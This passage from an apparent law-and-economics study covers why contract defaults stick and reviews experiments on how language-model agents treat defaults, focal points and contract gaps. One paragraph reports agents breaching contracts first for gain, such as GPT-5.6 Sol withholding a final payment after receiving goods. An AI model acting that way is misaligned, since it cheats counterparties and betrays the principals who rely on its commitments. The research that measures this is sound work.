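
### What an unusual request reveals

A party may also keep a default because of what the other side would infer from a request to change it. In discussing penalty defaults, Johnston argued that disclosing high stakes invites a higher price. Ben-Shahar and Pottow (2006), in *On the Stickiness of Default Rules*, develop this idea into a general explanation of why defaults persist. They argue that even a request that seems to reflect well on a party can arouse suspicion.

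*任意規定や雇用慣行の在り方が労働契約に与える影響* (坂井 2009), a Japanese review of the article, explains their example of an athlete who wants a clause that protects the player if injured. The athlete is more averse to risk than the team, so both could gain from the clause if the athlete accepted lower pay in return. But if such clauses are rare, the team may conclude that an athlete who asks for one is prone to injury, and demand a larger pay cut than the clause itself would justify.

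Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of players are sturdy and 20 percent are fragile, and that teams can't tell them apart.

| | Sturdy player | Fragile player |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of the clause to the team | 5 | 25 |
| Value of the clause to the player | 10 | 30 |

Even without the clause, a fragile player is worth 10 less to a team, for example because of missed games. Since one player in five is fragile, teams pay everyone 2 less than a sturdy player is worth.

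If contracts normally omit the clause, a team may take any request for it as a sign of fragility. It would then charge 25 for the clause and cut the player's other pay by 8. Asking would therefore cost any player 33, for a clause worth 10 to a sturdy player and 30 to a fragile one. So nobody asks, although the clause is worth 5 more to every player than it costs the team.

Now suppose that contracts normally include the clause. Its average cost is 9, so a sturdy player pays 9 for something worth 10. A sturdy player who offers to give up the clause would lose this gain of 1 but might convince the team that he is sturdy, which would raise his other pay by 2. Ben-Shahar and Pottow point out that the offer could also make the team suspect that the player doesn't plan to give full effort. If this suspicion costs him more than 1, the clause stays in the contract.

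Either contract can therefore persist among the same players and teams. How much a team learns from a player's request for the clause depends on how many other players make the same request, and if all of them do, the team learns nothing. An AI agent that asked for the clause on behalf of one player would raise the same suspicion as a human negotiator, but a widely used agent that asked for it on behalf of every player would raise none.

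### Terms that firms keep because others keep them

Kahan and Klausner, in *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, consider another reason standard terms persist. A term can become more valuable as more firms use it, which economists call increasing returns. Part of this value comes from past use, because courts have already interpreted a familiar term and lawyers know how it works. These are often called learning benefits. The rest, often called network benefits, comes from other firms' current and future use, since investors can compare contracts more easily when they contain the same terms.

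Schwartz and Scott model the problem using governments that issue bonds. Bond contracts are complicated, and buyers who have learned how one works can use that knowledge for every similar bond. A bond with an unfamiliar contract requires them to learn again and is harder to resell, so they avoid it or demand a higher interest rate. In the model, the governments don't communicate before they choose a contract. Each can keep the obsolete contract, use a substitute that works better, or introduce the best possible contract.

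| One state (rows), other states (columns) | Keep | Substitute | Innovate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, −2 |
| **Substitute** | −1, 1 | 2, 2 | −1, −2 |
| **Innovate** | −2, 1 | −2, −1 | 3, 3 |

All three matches are equilibria. Unlike the buyer and supplier in the remedy game, the states all prefer the same equilibrium, in which everyone innovates and gets 3. But a state that innovates alone gets −2, while a state that keeps the old contract gets 1 whatever the others do.

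Schwartz and Scott argue that states avoid the risk of innovating alone because they doubt each other's competence. If a state thinks the others are equally likely to keep the old contract or adopt the substitute, its average payoff from adopting the substitute would be 0.5, so it keeps the old contract.

They also say that even a small chance of error by others would upset the innovation equilibrium, but their payoffs don't support this. If *p* is the probability that the others innovate, innovating yields 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is more than 1 whenever *p* is above 0.6. The substitute is better than the old contract only if the chance that the others adopt it is above two-thirds. Once all the states were innovating, they could therefore tolerate considerable doubt about one another. Reaching that equilibrium is harder, because each state must first become more than 60 percent confident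 that the others will innovate.

#### The evidence from bonds

The pari passu clause (Latin for "on equal footing") had been standard in government bond contracts for about 200 years, but few people in the market seemed to understand what it meant. In 2000, a Brussels court ruled for a hedge fund that had rejected a debtor government's offer of new terms. The court read the clause to mean that the government couldn't pay the creditors who had accepted the offer unless it also paid the fund its full share.

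Financial experts rejected this interpretation, but Schwartz and Scott report that governments left the clause unchanged for more than a decade. In 2011, federal courts in New York adopted essentially the same interpretation in a case against Argentina. Governments began revising the clause only in late 2014. In 2016, Argentina settled with the most aggressive holdouts for 300 to 800 percent of the principal they were owed.

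The delay fits the model, but governments faced other obstacles besides coordination. A government that rewrote the clause in new bonds might have strengthened the hedge funds' interpretation of its old ones. The officials who issued the bonds also wanted them to sell easily, and nonstandard language made that harder.

A comparison of two markets gives better evidence. The "no recourse" clause protects a company's shareholders from some claims by its creditors. After courts limited this protection to claims for breach of contract, Robert Scott, Stephen Choi and Mitu Gulati examined more than 600 transactions to see who had updated the clause. In corporate bonds, a version from the 1880s remained dominant through 2019. In private equity takeovers, more than half of the contracts changed after industry meetings in 2012 where senior lawyers urged colleagues to revise the clause. The five leading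 law firms revised it in every contract they drafted after that year.

Schwartz and Scott attribute the difference to coordination, which is easier in a small market where the main lawyers can meet. But private equity investors also have more money at stake in each contract and watch its terms more closely, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coordination. Both clauses are also private boilerplate rather than legal defaults, so they show that a shared term can outlast its usefulness, but not how often legal defaults do.

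### Defaults that don't stick

Regulators sometimes want a default to stick. They set a "policy default" to the position that is good for most people, expecting only a minority with clear preferences to opt out (Credit Slips, *When Nudges Fail*, 2013). Willis (2013) argues in *When Nudges Fail* that such defaults can be "slippery" instead. According to the law-review site Jotwell, stickiness depends on economic, social and technological conditions, which firms can manipulate.

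A firm can undo a default if it has a motive and access to the consumers who must decide. Willis's main example is a US rule that bars banks from charging fees for certain card overdrafts unless the customer opts in. Banks earn money from overdrafts and deal with their customers constantly, so they have both a motive and the opportunity to persuade them to opt in. An employer that automatically enrolls workers in a pension plan usually has less reason to persuade them to leave.

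Effort and expense can also lead people either to keep a default or to opt out. If the opt-out form is tedious, more people will keep the default. But Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) show in *Rethinking Nudge* that a default can be slippery when information is difficult or expensive to get, because people who don't know what they are giving up may opt out without finding out. An AI agent that explained the choice to its principal would reduce this risk.

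Commercial firms routinely exclude some defaults without needing to be persuaded. The Uniform Commercial Code makes a seller liable for losses that it had "reason to know" the buyer would suffer. Schwartz and Scott explain that these losses have become hard to verify, which tempts buyers to exaggerate them. So sellers now commonly promise only to repair or replace defective goods. The Code also gives some sellers extra time to replace a defective delivery. Buyers that keep almost no stock can't wait, so they insist on contracts that rule out replacement.

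These examples limit how far one can generalize from Korobkin's students. Firms abandon a default when it repeatedly costs them money and they can replace it without depending on anyone outside the contract. The replacement is often crude. A repair clause, for example, leaves the buyer with nearly all the risk of further losses, including some that the seller could bear more cheaply. One would expect this if a better clause costs too much to design.

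### Persistence as an equilibrium

The causes of stickiness differ in what would have to change for a default to lose its hold.

| Cause | What it depends on | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and design | Cost | Cheaper drafting |
| Status quo bias | Human psychology | A negotiator without the bias |
| Fear of sending a bad signal | What others do | Many parties making the same request |
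| Learning and network benefits | What others do | Many parties changing together |

Keeping a default is an equilibrium in its own right only when the reason for keeping it depends on what others do. A government that keeps an old bond clause can't do better by changing alone while other governments keep it, and it would be just as unwilling to abandon a better clause that everyone used. Two firms that keep a default because a new clause is too expensive are also making their best choice, but they would make it whatever other firms did. A negotiator who overvalues the default could do better by changing alone.

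Experiments are needed to determine whether language models favor defaults as people do. But even an agent that has no such bias and can draft terms at no cost should follow a term it expects the other side to insist on.

This persistence is useful when the default has selected a good equilibrium. In the original remedy game, the supplier's agent should keep naming lost profits as long as it believes the buyer's agent is more than 60 percent likely to do the same. A few badly designed or stubborn agents therefore won't destroy the convention, and principals can rely on it when they plan.

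The same arithmetic favors keeping a bad default. In the bond game, a state that believes there is a 50 percent chance the others will innovate should still keep the obsolete contract, even though every state would gain 2 if they all innovated.

If only their own payoffs matter, two agents that can talk can escape lock-in by agreeing to replace the term and adjust the price. Lock-in is more serious when a contract's value depends on outsiders, such as investors who may later buy a bond, or when agents must choose a term before they can talk to each other. In either case, one pair of agents can't change the convention by agreement. Private equity lawyers changed theirs by meeting, and Schwartz and Scott suggest that an international agency could help bond issuers by reviewing contracts and announcing better terms.

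A lawmaker could play the same role by changing the default, but legal defaults can also change slowly. The Code's law of sales took its current form by 1952, and Schwartz and Scott found that it had not changed materially by 2021.

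## How AI agents respond to defaults and focal points

When choosing alone, many language models keep a default more often than people do, even though software need not share the attachment to the status quo that partly explains why people keep defaults. The models tend to keep the default less often when they reason at length, and two strong recent models ignored a named price that had no effect on their payoffs. These results do not settle whether two agents would use a legal default to choose between equilibria, because that also requires each agent to predict what the other will do.

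### Keeping a default when choosing alone

In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) gave 14 language models a game that psychologists designed for people. The player sees a table of baskets and knows what each type of prize is worth, but not how many of each type a basket holds. The player can reveal cells of the table, then picks a basket and scores its value minus 2 points for each cell revealed. In half of the games, the player can first accept or decline a default basket, which is the one with the most prizes regardless of what they are worth.

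People picked that basket 51 percent of the time when it was not the default and 88 percent of the time when it was. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini always picked it when it was the default, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 Mini did so 99 percent of the time. The rates for GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models did not differ significantly from the human rate of 88 percent.

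Accepting every default was a good strategy in this game, so a high acceptance rate is not in itself a sign of poor judgment. An earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), covered eight older models. The four that always took the default earned about 180 points on average, compared with 175 for people and 184 for an ideal player.

Suggestions are a better test, because the researchers chose the suggested basket at random and revealed one of its high counts for free. When the suggestion came at the start of the game, people took it 35 percent of the time, and eight of the 14 models took it significantly more often. Most models also earned less than people in these games, and only the strongest, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, matched people on both measures.

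GPT-5 took the default basket 99 percent of the time at its lowest reasoning setting. The medium setting made it take the default less often than people did, but cost about 100 times as much. Firms that run many agents cheaply may therefore end up with agents that accept defaults almost automatically.

#### Agents that use a screen

AI agents often encounter defaults on web pages. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents buy food for a meal from an imitation online grocery store. The agents ran on six models, one larger and one smaller from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used the store through a browser and chose between two products in each of six categories.

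In some stores, one product in each category was preselected, and in others, one product was labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product was preselected or labeled, so an agent that ignored these cues would choose that product about half the time.

| Share of choices that went to the favored product | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | about 50% | about 50% |
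| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Label for customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84 percent of the time without reasoning but only 48 percent of the time with high reasoning, where the default had no visible effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept every preselected product.

Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which influences work on agents but does not protect them from influence. A simpler reading is that agents that reason respond to other customers' satisfaction because it is a sensible reason to choose a product, and discount preselection because it gives no information about quality. If so, they might still follow a default that helps them predict another party's choice.

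### How wording changes a default's pull

In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) studied four-player games rather than individual choices. They tested GPT-5.1, three sizes of GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B.

In the common-pool game, each member can take up to 30 tokens from a shared resource, and each token is worth less the more the group takes. The group earns most if everyone takes between 11 and 12, but in equilibrium each member takes about 18.

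In the public-good game, each member has 50 units of money and can contribute up to 30. If contributions total at least 60, all members keep everything they have left. Otherwise they keep only a tenth of it. Any set of contributions totaling exactly 60 is an equilibrium, because a member who gave less would bring the total below 60 and lose far more than the contribution. There are 19,871 such equilibria in whole numbers, plus one in which nobody contributes.

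The researchers added a default value to the prompt and measured its net pull, which is the probability a default adds to its own value. For a default value *d*,

net pull = P(model chooses *d* when *d* is the default) − P(model chooses *d* when there is no default).

If a model would take 18 tokens with probability 0.2 when it is given no default and 0.9 when 18 is the default, the net pull is 0.7. A net pull of 0 means that the default made no difference, and a negative one means that the default made the model less likely to choose the default value. The seven models output the probability of each answer, so the researchers did not have to estimate these probabilities by sampling thousands of answers.

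Four versions of the sentence that introduced the default gave quite different results.

| How the prompt described the default | Average net pull, common-pool game | Average net pull, public-good game |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, but open to change | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Pre-filled, to keep or replace | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Shown by default, with an invitation to select any number | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Suggested by the system | 0.70 | 0.32 |

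The permissive wording, which invited the model to select any number, had the weakest pull in both games. The difference between wordings was drastic in some models, such as Llama, whose average net pull in the public-good game was 0.97 under the pre-selected wording and 0 under the permissive one.

The figures reported by Montero-Porras and colleagues do not clearly support their conclusion that wording matters more than the choice of model. Under the pre-selected wording alone, net pull in the public-good game ranged from 0 for Gemma to 0.97 for Llama, a much wider gap than between the averages for any two wordings. A firm would need to know both the model and the wording to predict how its agent will respond.

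Statutes often introduce a default rule with a phrase such as "unless otherwise agreed," which is closer to the permissive wording than to the other three. If agents respond to legal text as these models responded to the prompt, a default quoted from a statute would influence them less than the same term on a pre-filled form. The default also had less influence when the models could choose only 0, 15 or 30, and many legal terms, like the remedy in the remedy game, have only a few plausible alternatives.

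The experiment may overstate how strongly a default would influence an agent at work. Each model made a single decision and had to answer with a number without reasoning first. The default line also began by stating the value as the model's own contribution or extraction for that round, which could look like a decision it had already made. Some models followed even a default that had no strategic justification. When the default was 26 tokens, for example, GPT-5.1 took 26 with a probability of at least 0.92 under every wording.

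People also move toward such defaults. In an earlier experiment with the common-pool game, they moved 44 percent of the way from their usual choice toward a default of 11 and 63 percent of the way toward a default of 23. The models went slightly past the default of 11 on average and moved 59 percent of the way toward 23.

The default's measured effect in the public-good game is not a focal effect. The prompt did not say that the other group members saw the same default, so a model had no basis for predicting that they would follow it. With that information, the game could have tested equilibrium selection, because it has thousands of equilibria and a default contribution of 15 each would bring the group's total to exactly 60.

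### Matching a partner without a default

Agents can sometimes make the same choice simply because they think alike. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Under one instruction, respondents just picked an option, while under another they earned points only if they picked the same option as a partner they could not communicate with.

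The coordination index measures how well a group does at this. It is the probability that two respondents drawn at random from the group gave the same answer. If *n* respondents answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, then

coordination index = Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

Suppose ten respondents choose among five options, and six pick one while four pick another. The index is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or about 0.47. Multiplying it by the number of options gives a normalized index of 2.33. On this scale, random choice scores about 1 and full agreement scores 5.

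The main results cover seven models that anyone can download: three Llama models with 70 billion parameters, two Qwen models with 72 billion, and two GPT-oss models with 20 billion and 120 billion. The full set of more than 20 models also included GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. When asked to match, the seven main models as a group did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse than people on the Nottingham questions. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups because their answers varied less. The table gives the normalized index for the large Llama and Qwen models separately.

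| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, just pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, just pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

When people had to match someone, they changed their answers a great deal and their scores rose by 65 percent or more, while the models' scores rose by only 7 to 13 percent. The models matched mostly because they had similar inclinations from the start, and only slightly because they adapted to the task. The design also favors the models, because about a third of the pairs behind the Llama scores and half of those behind the Qwen scores compare a model with itself, since each model answered every question 90 times.

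One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario as options. People trying to match each other's answers mostly chose Florida, but the models tended to choose whichever option came first. Because the researchers shuffled the list between runs, the models gave different answers in different runs. Two firms' agents could fail to match in the same way if they listed possible terms in different orders.

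Coordination improved when the prompt placed the model and its partner in Nottingham and asked it to decide as a local person would. The Llama score for matching rose from 2.50 to 2.66 and the Qwen score from 2.14 to 2.31. The scores fell to 2.05 and 1.77 when the prompt instead listed four general features that can make an option stand out, such as being unique or central. General advice about what stands out can point different models to different options. The Nottingham prompt gave the models a shared and specific point of reference, and a legal default would be more specific still.

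Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning level of the two GPT-oss models and found that more reasoning brought no clear improvement and sometimes made performance worse. At higher levels, the larger model often produced a long rationale and then settled on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option. Reasoning can eliminate bad options, but an agent needs some further fact to choose among equally good ones.

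### Cues when interests conflict

In those questions, a model and its partner had the same goal, so similarity could only help. It can hurt when their goals differ. In tests by Cobben and colleagues, for example, two copies of one model often each chose its own side's option.

A legal default might make similarity between agents an advantage again. Two copies of a model that reason identically will name different remedies if each picks its own side's favorite, but they will name the same remedy if each picks the one the law provides.

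Aharon and colleagues also used a game called the Bargaining Table, which offers some evidence that a model can follow a shared cue against its own interest. Two players each have a square on a board with discs of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to either themselves or the other player. If they agree on who gets a disc, that player receives its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Every way of dividing the discs is an equilibrium, so a board with five discs has 32 equilibria.

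Each disc is a small battle of the sexes game in which the players' interests conflict sharply. For a disc worth 10, a player gets 10 if both assign it to that player, 0 if both assign it to the other, and −2 if they disagree. The first outcome is therefore 12 better than disagreement, and the second is 2 better. By the formula for giving way, a player should concede the disc only if the other is more than 12/14, or about 86 percent, likely to claim it.

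GPT-oss played against choices that university students had made in an earlier experiment. The larger version behaved much like a simple strategy that gives every disc to the nearer player, and it rarely disagreed with the students. It averaged 28.5 points, and the students averaged 32.0. Students paired with the smaller version averaged only 18.8, although that version earned about as much as the larger one.

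Telling each version to maximize its own payoff lowered the larger version's average to 27.3 and the smaller version's from 28.5 to 25.3. A principal who tells an agent to be greedy may get less, because the agent claims more discs that its partner also claims. As in the matching questions, more reasoning did not raise payoffs.

Of these experiments, this one is closest to the remedy game because the players' interests conflict and a visible cue points to one equilibrium. However, the cue was spatial, and GPT-oss was the only model tested. Its partner was always human, so the result does not show that two AI agents would both follow such a cue.

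### A price that nobody has to pay

A default can also influence people by giving them a figure they feel entitled to. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) used an investment game to test whether AI agents respond this way.

A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a machine to one buyer's needs, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the machine. The seller must decide whether to adapt it before the parties settle a price, and the buyer then makes a single offer. Once the seller has spent the money, accepting $1,000 is better than getting nothing, so the buyer has no reason to offer more. A seller who foresees this will not adapt the machine, and the two parties miss out on a net gain of $4,000. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

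An option to buy at $15,000 can solve the problem. The buyer will use it only if the machine is worth more than $15,000, which it is only if the seller adapts it, so the seller earns $7,000 by adapting. If the buyer can ignore the option and make a low offer instead, the seller loses this protection, at least in theory.

Yao and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in three pairings, with 96 games per pairing under each arrangement. The human figures come from a separate laboratory experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz.

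| What the buyer can do after the seller's decision | Human pairs in which the seller adapted | AI pairs in which the seller adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Offer any price, with no contract | 41.5% | 0 of 288 |
| Offer any price, with $15,000 as a non-binding reference price | no human group | 0 of 288 |
| Buy at $15,000 or not at all | 90.9% | 288 of 288 |
| Buy at $15,000 or offer another price | 67.2% | 0 of 288 |

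Hoppe and Schmitz attribute the 67.2 percent to the contract's role as a reference point. A seller who has read a price of $15,000 may feel entitled to something near it and reject an insulting offer, even at a cost. A buyer who expects this will offer more. But in separate tests, all 768 AI sellers accepted when told that they had already adapted the machine and now faced a low offer.

The result held when the researchers removed the instruction to maximize profit, described the rules in plain language without payoff formulas, or stopped saying that the parties would never meet again. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved almost identically. Across all the variants, only two of 5,194 sellers adapted the machine when the buyer was free to set the price. The parties never exchanged messages, though, and the buyer always had a single final offer.

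In one variation, the agents followed their fallback closely. When the seller made the final offer and there was no contract, every seller adapted, because it could ask for nearly the full $22,000. When the buyer also had a right to buy at $15,000, no seller adapted. That right capped the seller's profit from an adapted machine at $7,000, while an unadapted one could bring in nearly $10,000. The agents thus responded strongly to a price that one side could enforce, but did not respond at all to a price that was written down without being enforceable.

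If other agents behave the same way, a default may not give them the baseline for bargaining that McAdams thinks it gives people. Agents like Opus and Sol would probably demand compensation for giving up a default only if they expected the other side to pay it.

The experiment provides much less evidence about equilibrium selection. Once the parties have entered the deal, game theory predicts only one investment outcome under each arrangement, so the reference price could not select among equilibria. The prompt also stated that the price "binds no one and changes no rule or payoff." An agent that cared only about profit was therefore right to ignore the price. The same agent might still follow a default in a game where doing so would increase its profit.

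### When an agent that reasons should follow a default

The shopping agents usually kept a product that somebody else had selected, while Opus and Sol ignored a price that somebody else had named. Several differences between the experiments could explain this contrast. Opus and Sol are newer models and could reason before every move. They also knew the exact payoff of each outcome, whereas an agent choosing between two brands of pasta has no figure to maximize. The prompt given to Opus and Sol disclaimed the reference price, while the store put the selected product in the shopping agents' baskets. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time in the same setting, so their relative importance is unknown.

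The results are consistent with agents following defaults for two distinct reasons. An agent may keep a default out of habit, because the value is already there, or for the strategic reason that it expects its partner to follow the default too. Reasoning seems to weaken the habit but should not weaken the strategic reason. In the remedy game, a supplier's agent that calculates as carefully as Opus and Sol did should accept the default remedy whenever it is more than 60 percent sure that the buyer's agent will name it.

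It is harder to say what the agent would believe about its partner, because calculation alone gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over the other. The GPT-oss models faced a similar problem with the matching questions, where they reasoned at length and then chose arbitrarily. They had no default to consider, and the prompt about Nottingham suggests that a shared point of reference can supply the missing reason. But a careful agent might also conclude that a default binds nobody, as the reference price bound nobody, and disregard it. If both agents reasoned this way, they would face the same problem as they would without a default.

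Two agents would match if both chose the default out of habit alone. If each independently named the default remedy 92 percent of the time, the rate at which shopping agents without reasoning kept a preselected product, they would match 85 percent of the time (0.92² + 0.08²). At the 86 percent rate of agents with high reasoning, they would match 76 percent of the time. If both behaved like Gemini 3.5 Flash with high reasoning, they would match only half the time, about as often as in the mixed equilibrium.

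These figures are probably too optimistic, because the shopping agents had no stake in either product, whereas the supplier's agent would have to give up its preferred remedy. Habit is also an unreliable basis for a convention. It varied between models and with the wording of a single sentence, so a software update on one side could undo it without either firm noticing. An agent that follows the default because it expects its partner to do so still has a reason to follow it when the wording changes, as long as it recognizes the rule and expects its partner to recognize it too.

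None of these experiments gave two AI agents a legal default in a game with several equilibria. The closest evidence is the gain that Cobben and colleagues measured from a mediator's recommendation, but that gain is an average over six types of game, some of which involve no choice between equilibria.

A direct test could follow McAdams and Nadler's contract experiment with law students. Two agents would each name a remedy, knowing that the other had read the same default. The researchers would reverse the default for half the pairs. As in the original, a version with only one equilibrium would help separate a focal effect from habit or deference to the law.

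## Gaps in AI agents' contracts and filling them by prediction

A default rule applies only where a contract has a gap. In experiments, AI agents left useful clauses out of their contracts, even though they can draft with so little effort that they might in theory leave almost no gaps. Some gaps would remain even if drafting took no effort. A court could fill them with a language model's prediction of the missing term instead of a fixed rule. Two agents could also use such a prediction to settle on the same term before they sign, if they could rely on getting the same prediction.

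### Why cheap drafting leaves some gaps

*Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) uses a model by the economists Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry to explain why contracts might become more complete. The model separates the cost of foreseeing events and drafting clauses from the cost of proving a breach later. In the model, even tiny drafting costs make it best to leave a contract imprecise, but the cost of proof does not, however large it is. If language models make drafting almost free, contracts should become more precise.

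Drafting costs matter so much because each new category has to be distinguished from all the others. A contract with 10 grades of quality has 45 pairs to tell apart, and an eleventh grade adds 10 more. A 101st grade adds 100 pairs and is worth very little. Cheaper drafting therefore leads to more detailed contracts, but the parties will still stop adding grades at some point as long as each distinction costs something.

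Some gaps would remain even at zero cost. An agent can't write a specific clause for an event it hasn't thought of, only a general phrase such as "reasonable efforts," which leaves the question to a court. A clause is also useless if it depends on a fact that nobody can prove, and Rinehart doubts that data logs or a model's own explanations would meet legal standards of proof. Computation is another limit, since twenty yes-or-no events can combine in more than a million ways and forty in more than a trillion.

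Disagreement is the cause of gaps that matters most for equilibrium selection. Arbel and Hoffman point out that parties may leave a matter out because they overlooked it, because a clause would cost too much, or because they knew they disagreed and didn't want to fight about it. Cheap drafting doesn't resolve disagreement. Two agents that want different remedies may sign without naming one if they are free to, and the law's default then becomes the remedy.

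### What agents leave out

So far, agents don't seem to write many of the clauses they could easily draft. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) simulates a caterer's agent and a customer's agent who negotiate a contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over 11 weeks, while ingredient prices change, food spoils and deliveries to the caterer go missing. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in all nine pairings and reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts.

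None of the contracts had a clause for what happens if the caterer falls short. Such a clause could let the caterer substitute other dishes or make up the shortfall later, or let the customer pay less or end the deal. In the four more predictable settings, all nine pairings reached contracts that left both sides better off, on average, than no deal. In the two most unpredictable settings, only three pairings did so in one and seven in the other. A simple bargaining program that concedes more as the deadline approaches could find contracts that benefited both sides even in the unpredictable settings.

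Sajja and colleagues count a contract as incomplete if it leaves the parties' actions open or if events make its terms impossible to meet. By this measure, the agents' contracts were 93.8 percent complete on average. When prompted to include clauses for contingencies, the agents did, but their contracts became hardly more complete or easier to keep. Such clauses did improve the best contracts the researchers could compute, so the agents probably chose the wrong clauses or wrote them badly. A legal default on shortfalls could help, but only if lawmakers chose its content better than the agents chose their clauses.

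The agents also broke contracts when they stood to gain from it. In a separate test, the researchers gave them ready-made contracts and paired them with a program that complied as long as its partner did. The agents were the first to break the contract in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol, as the customer, typically withheld the last payment once it had all the goods. Making contracts easier to keep did not reduce the rate of breach, but prompts that told the agents not to break a contract first, or gave them incentives such as repeated dealings, lowered it to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent.

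### Contracts that someone enforces

The simulation had no court, so a breach cost an agent nothing except its partner's retaliation. Agents behave differently when a contract changes their payoffs. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six language models in four games that reward selfish play, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without any mechanism to support cooperation, the models defected throughout. The researchers then compared four mechanisms:

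- playing repeatedly with the same partner
- playing with changing partners whose past behavior is visible
- letting a mediator choose for the players who delegate to it
- signing a contract that makes one player pay another for certain actions.

Contracts and mediation worked best. Cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when partners changed, as they often would among agents that trade with many firms.

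In their prisoner's dilemma, a legal default could replace such a contract. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other player with 0. Suppose the players have promised to cooperate, and the law's default remedy is lost profits. A lone defector then owes the other player the 2 it expected, and keeps 1. A player who cooperates gets 2 whatever the other does, so both cooperate.

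If the default covers only out-of-pocket loss, the defector owes 1, the amount the other player lost by cooperating. Each player then gets the same payoff from cooperating as from defecting, whatever the other does, so every combination of choices is an equilibrium. The default remedy can therefore determine whether there is a selection problem.

Players in *CoopEval* must first agree on a contract, which is itself a selection problem. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism they study makes the better outcome possible in equilibrium, but worse equilibria can remain. A default remedy takes effect even if the parties haven't negotiated its size.

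### Contracts in code and in ordinary language

A program can enforce a contract written in code, while a contract in ordinary language needs an interpreter. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of contract in a game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, and a player must give up a chip of the matching color to enter each square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they may need each other's help. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over.

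Before moving, the players could negotiate which squares each would pay for on the other's behalf. In the coded version, a program stored the agreement as a list of squares and transferred the chips automatically. In the ordinary-language version, another language model read the whole negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered it. With or without a contract, players could also make promises during play that they were free to break.

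On boards where neither player could reach the goal alone, both reached it in 79 percent of games with coded contracts, 61 percent with no contract and 46 percent with ordinary-language contracts. Both kinds of contract covered roughly 1.3 squares per player. Each player needed two chips from the other, so most contracts had a gap that the players had to fill with further deals. Players with coded contracts proposed 3.0 such deals per game, compared with 1.4 for players with ordinary-language contracts.

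When agents with ordinary-language contracts refused a further deal, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for agents with coded contracts. A coded contract is a list of squares, which may make its gaps easier to see. If so, the form of a contract also matters for legal defaults, because an agent that doesn't notice a gap has no reason to look up the rule that fills it.

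On boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 percent and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. In about half of these contracts, each side paid for the same number of squares, even though the stronger player could have managed alone. When the players negotiated over shares of the final points, the contracts were often lopsided, and in 39 percent of cases only one player received anything. A court trying to reconstruct what two agents would have agreed on might therefore get different answers depending on the format of the negotiation. The evidence comes from six older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each playing against a copy of itself.

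### The cooperation gap

Even a well-enforced contract can produce a poor result if it can't distinguish situations that call for different actions. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, prove a theorem about this loss. They use "mechanism" for any set of rules, payments and penalties that someone might impose on the parties. Let ω be the state of the world, *W*\*(ω) the highest total payoff possible in that state, and *W*(*M*, ω) the highest total payoff in any equilibrium under mechanism *M*. The cooperation gap is the average difference between the two:

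Δ(*M*) = E[*W*\*(ω) − *W*(*M*, ω)].

The theorem states that the gap is greater than zero for every available mechanism if the mechanisms are too coarse in a particular sense.

Suppose a contract doesn't specify how fast a supplier must deliver, and only the buyer knows whether its stock is low or adequate.

| | Stock low (20% chance) | Stock adequate (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra value of fast delivery to the buyer | 10 | 1 |
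| Extra cost to the supplier | 4 | 4 |
| Net gain from fast delivery | 6 | −3 |

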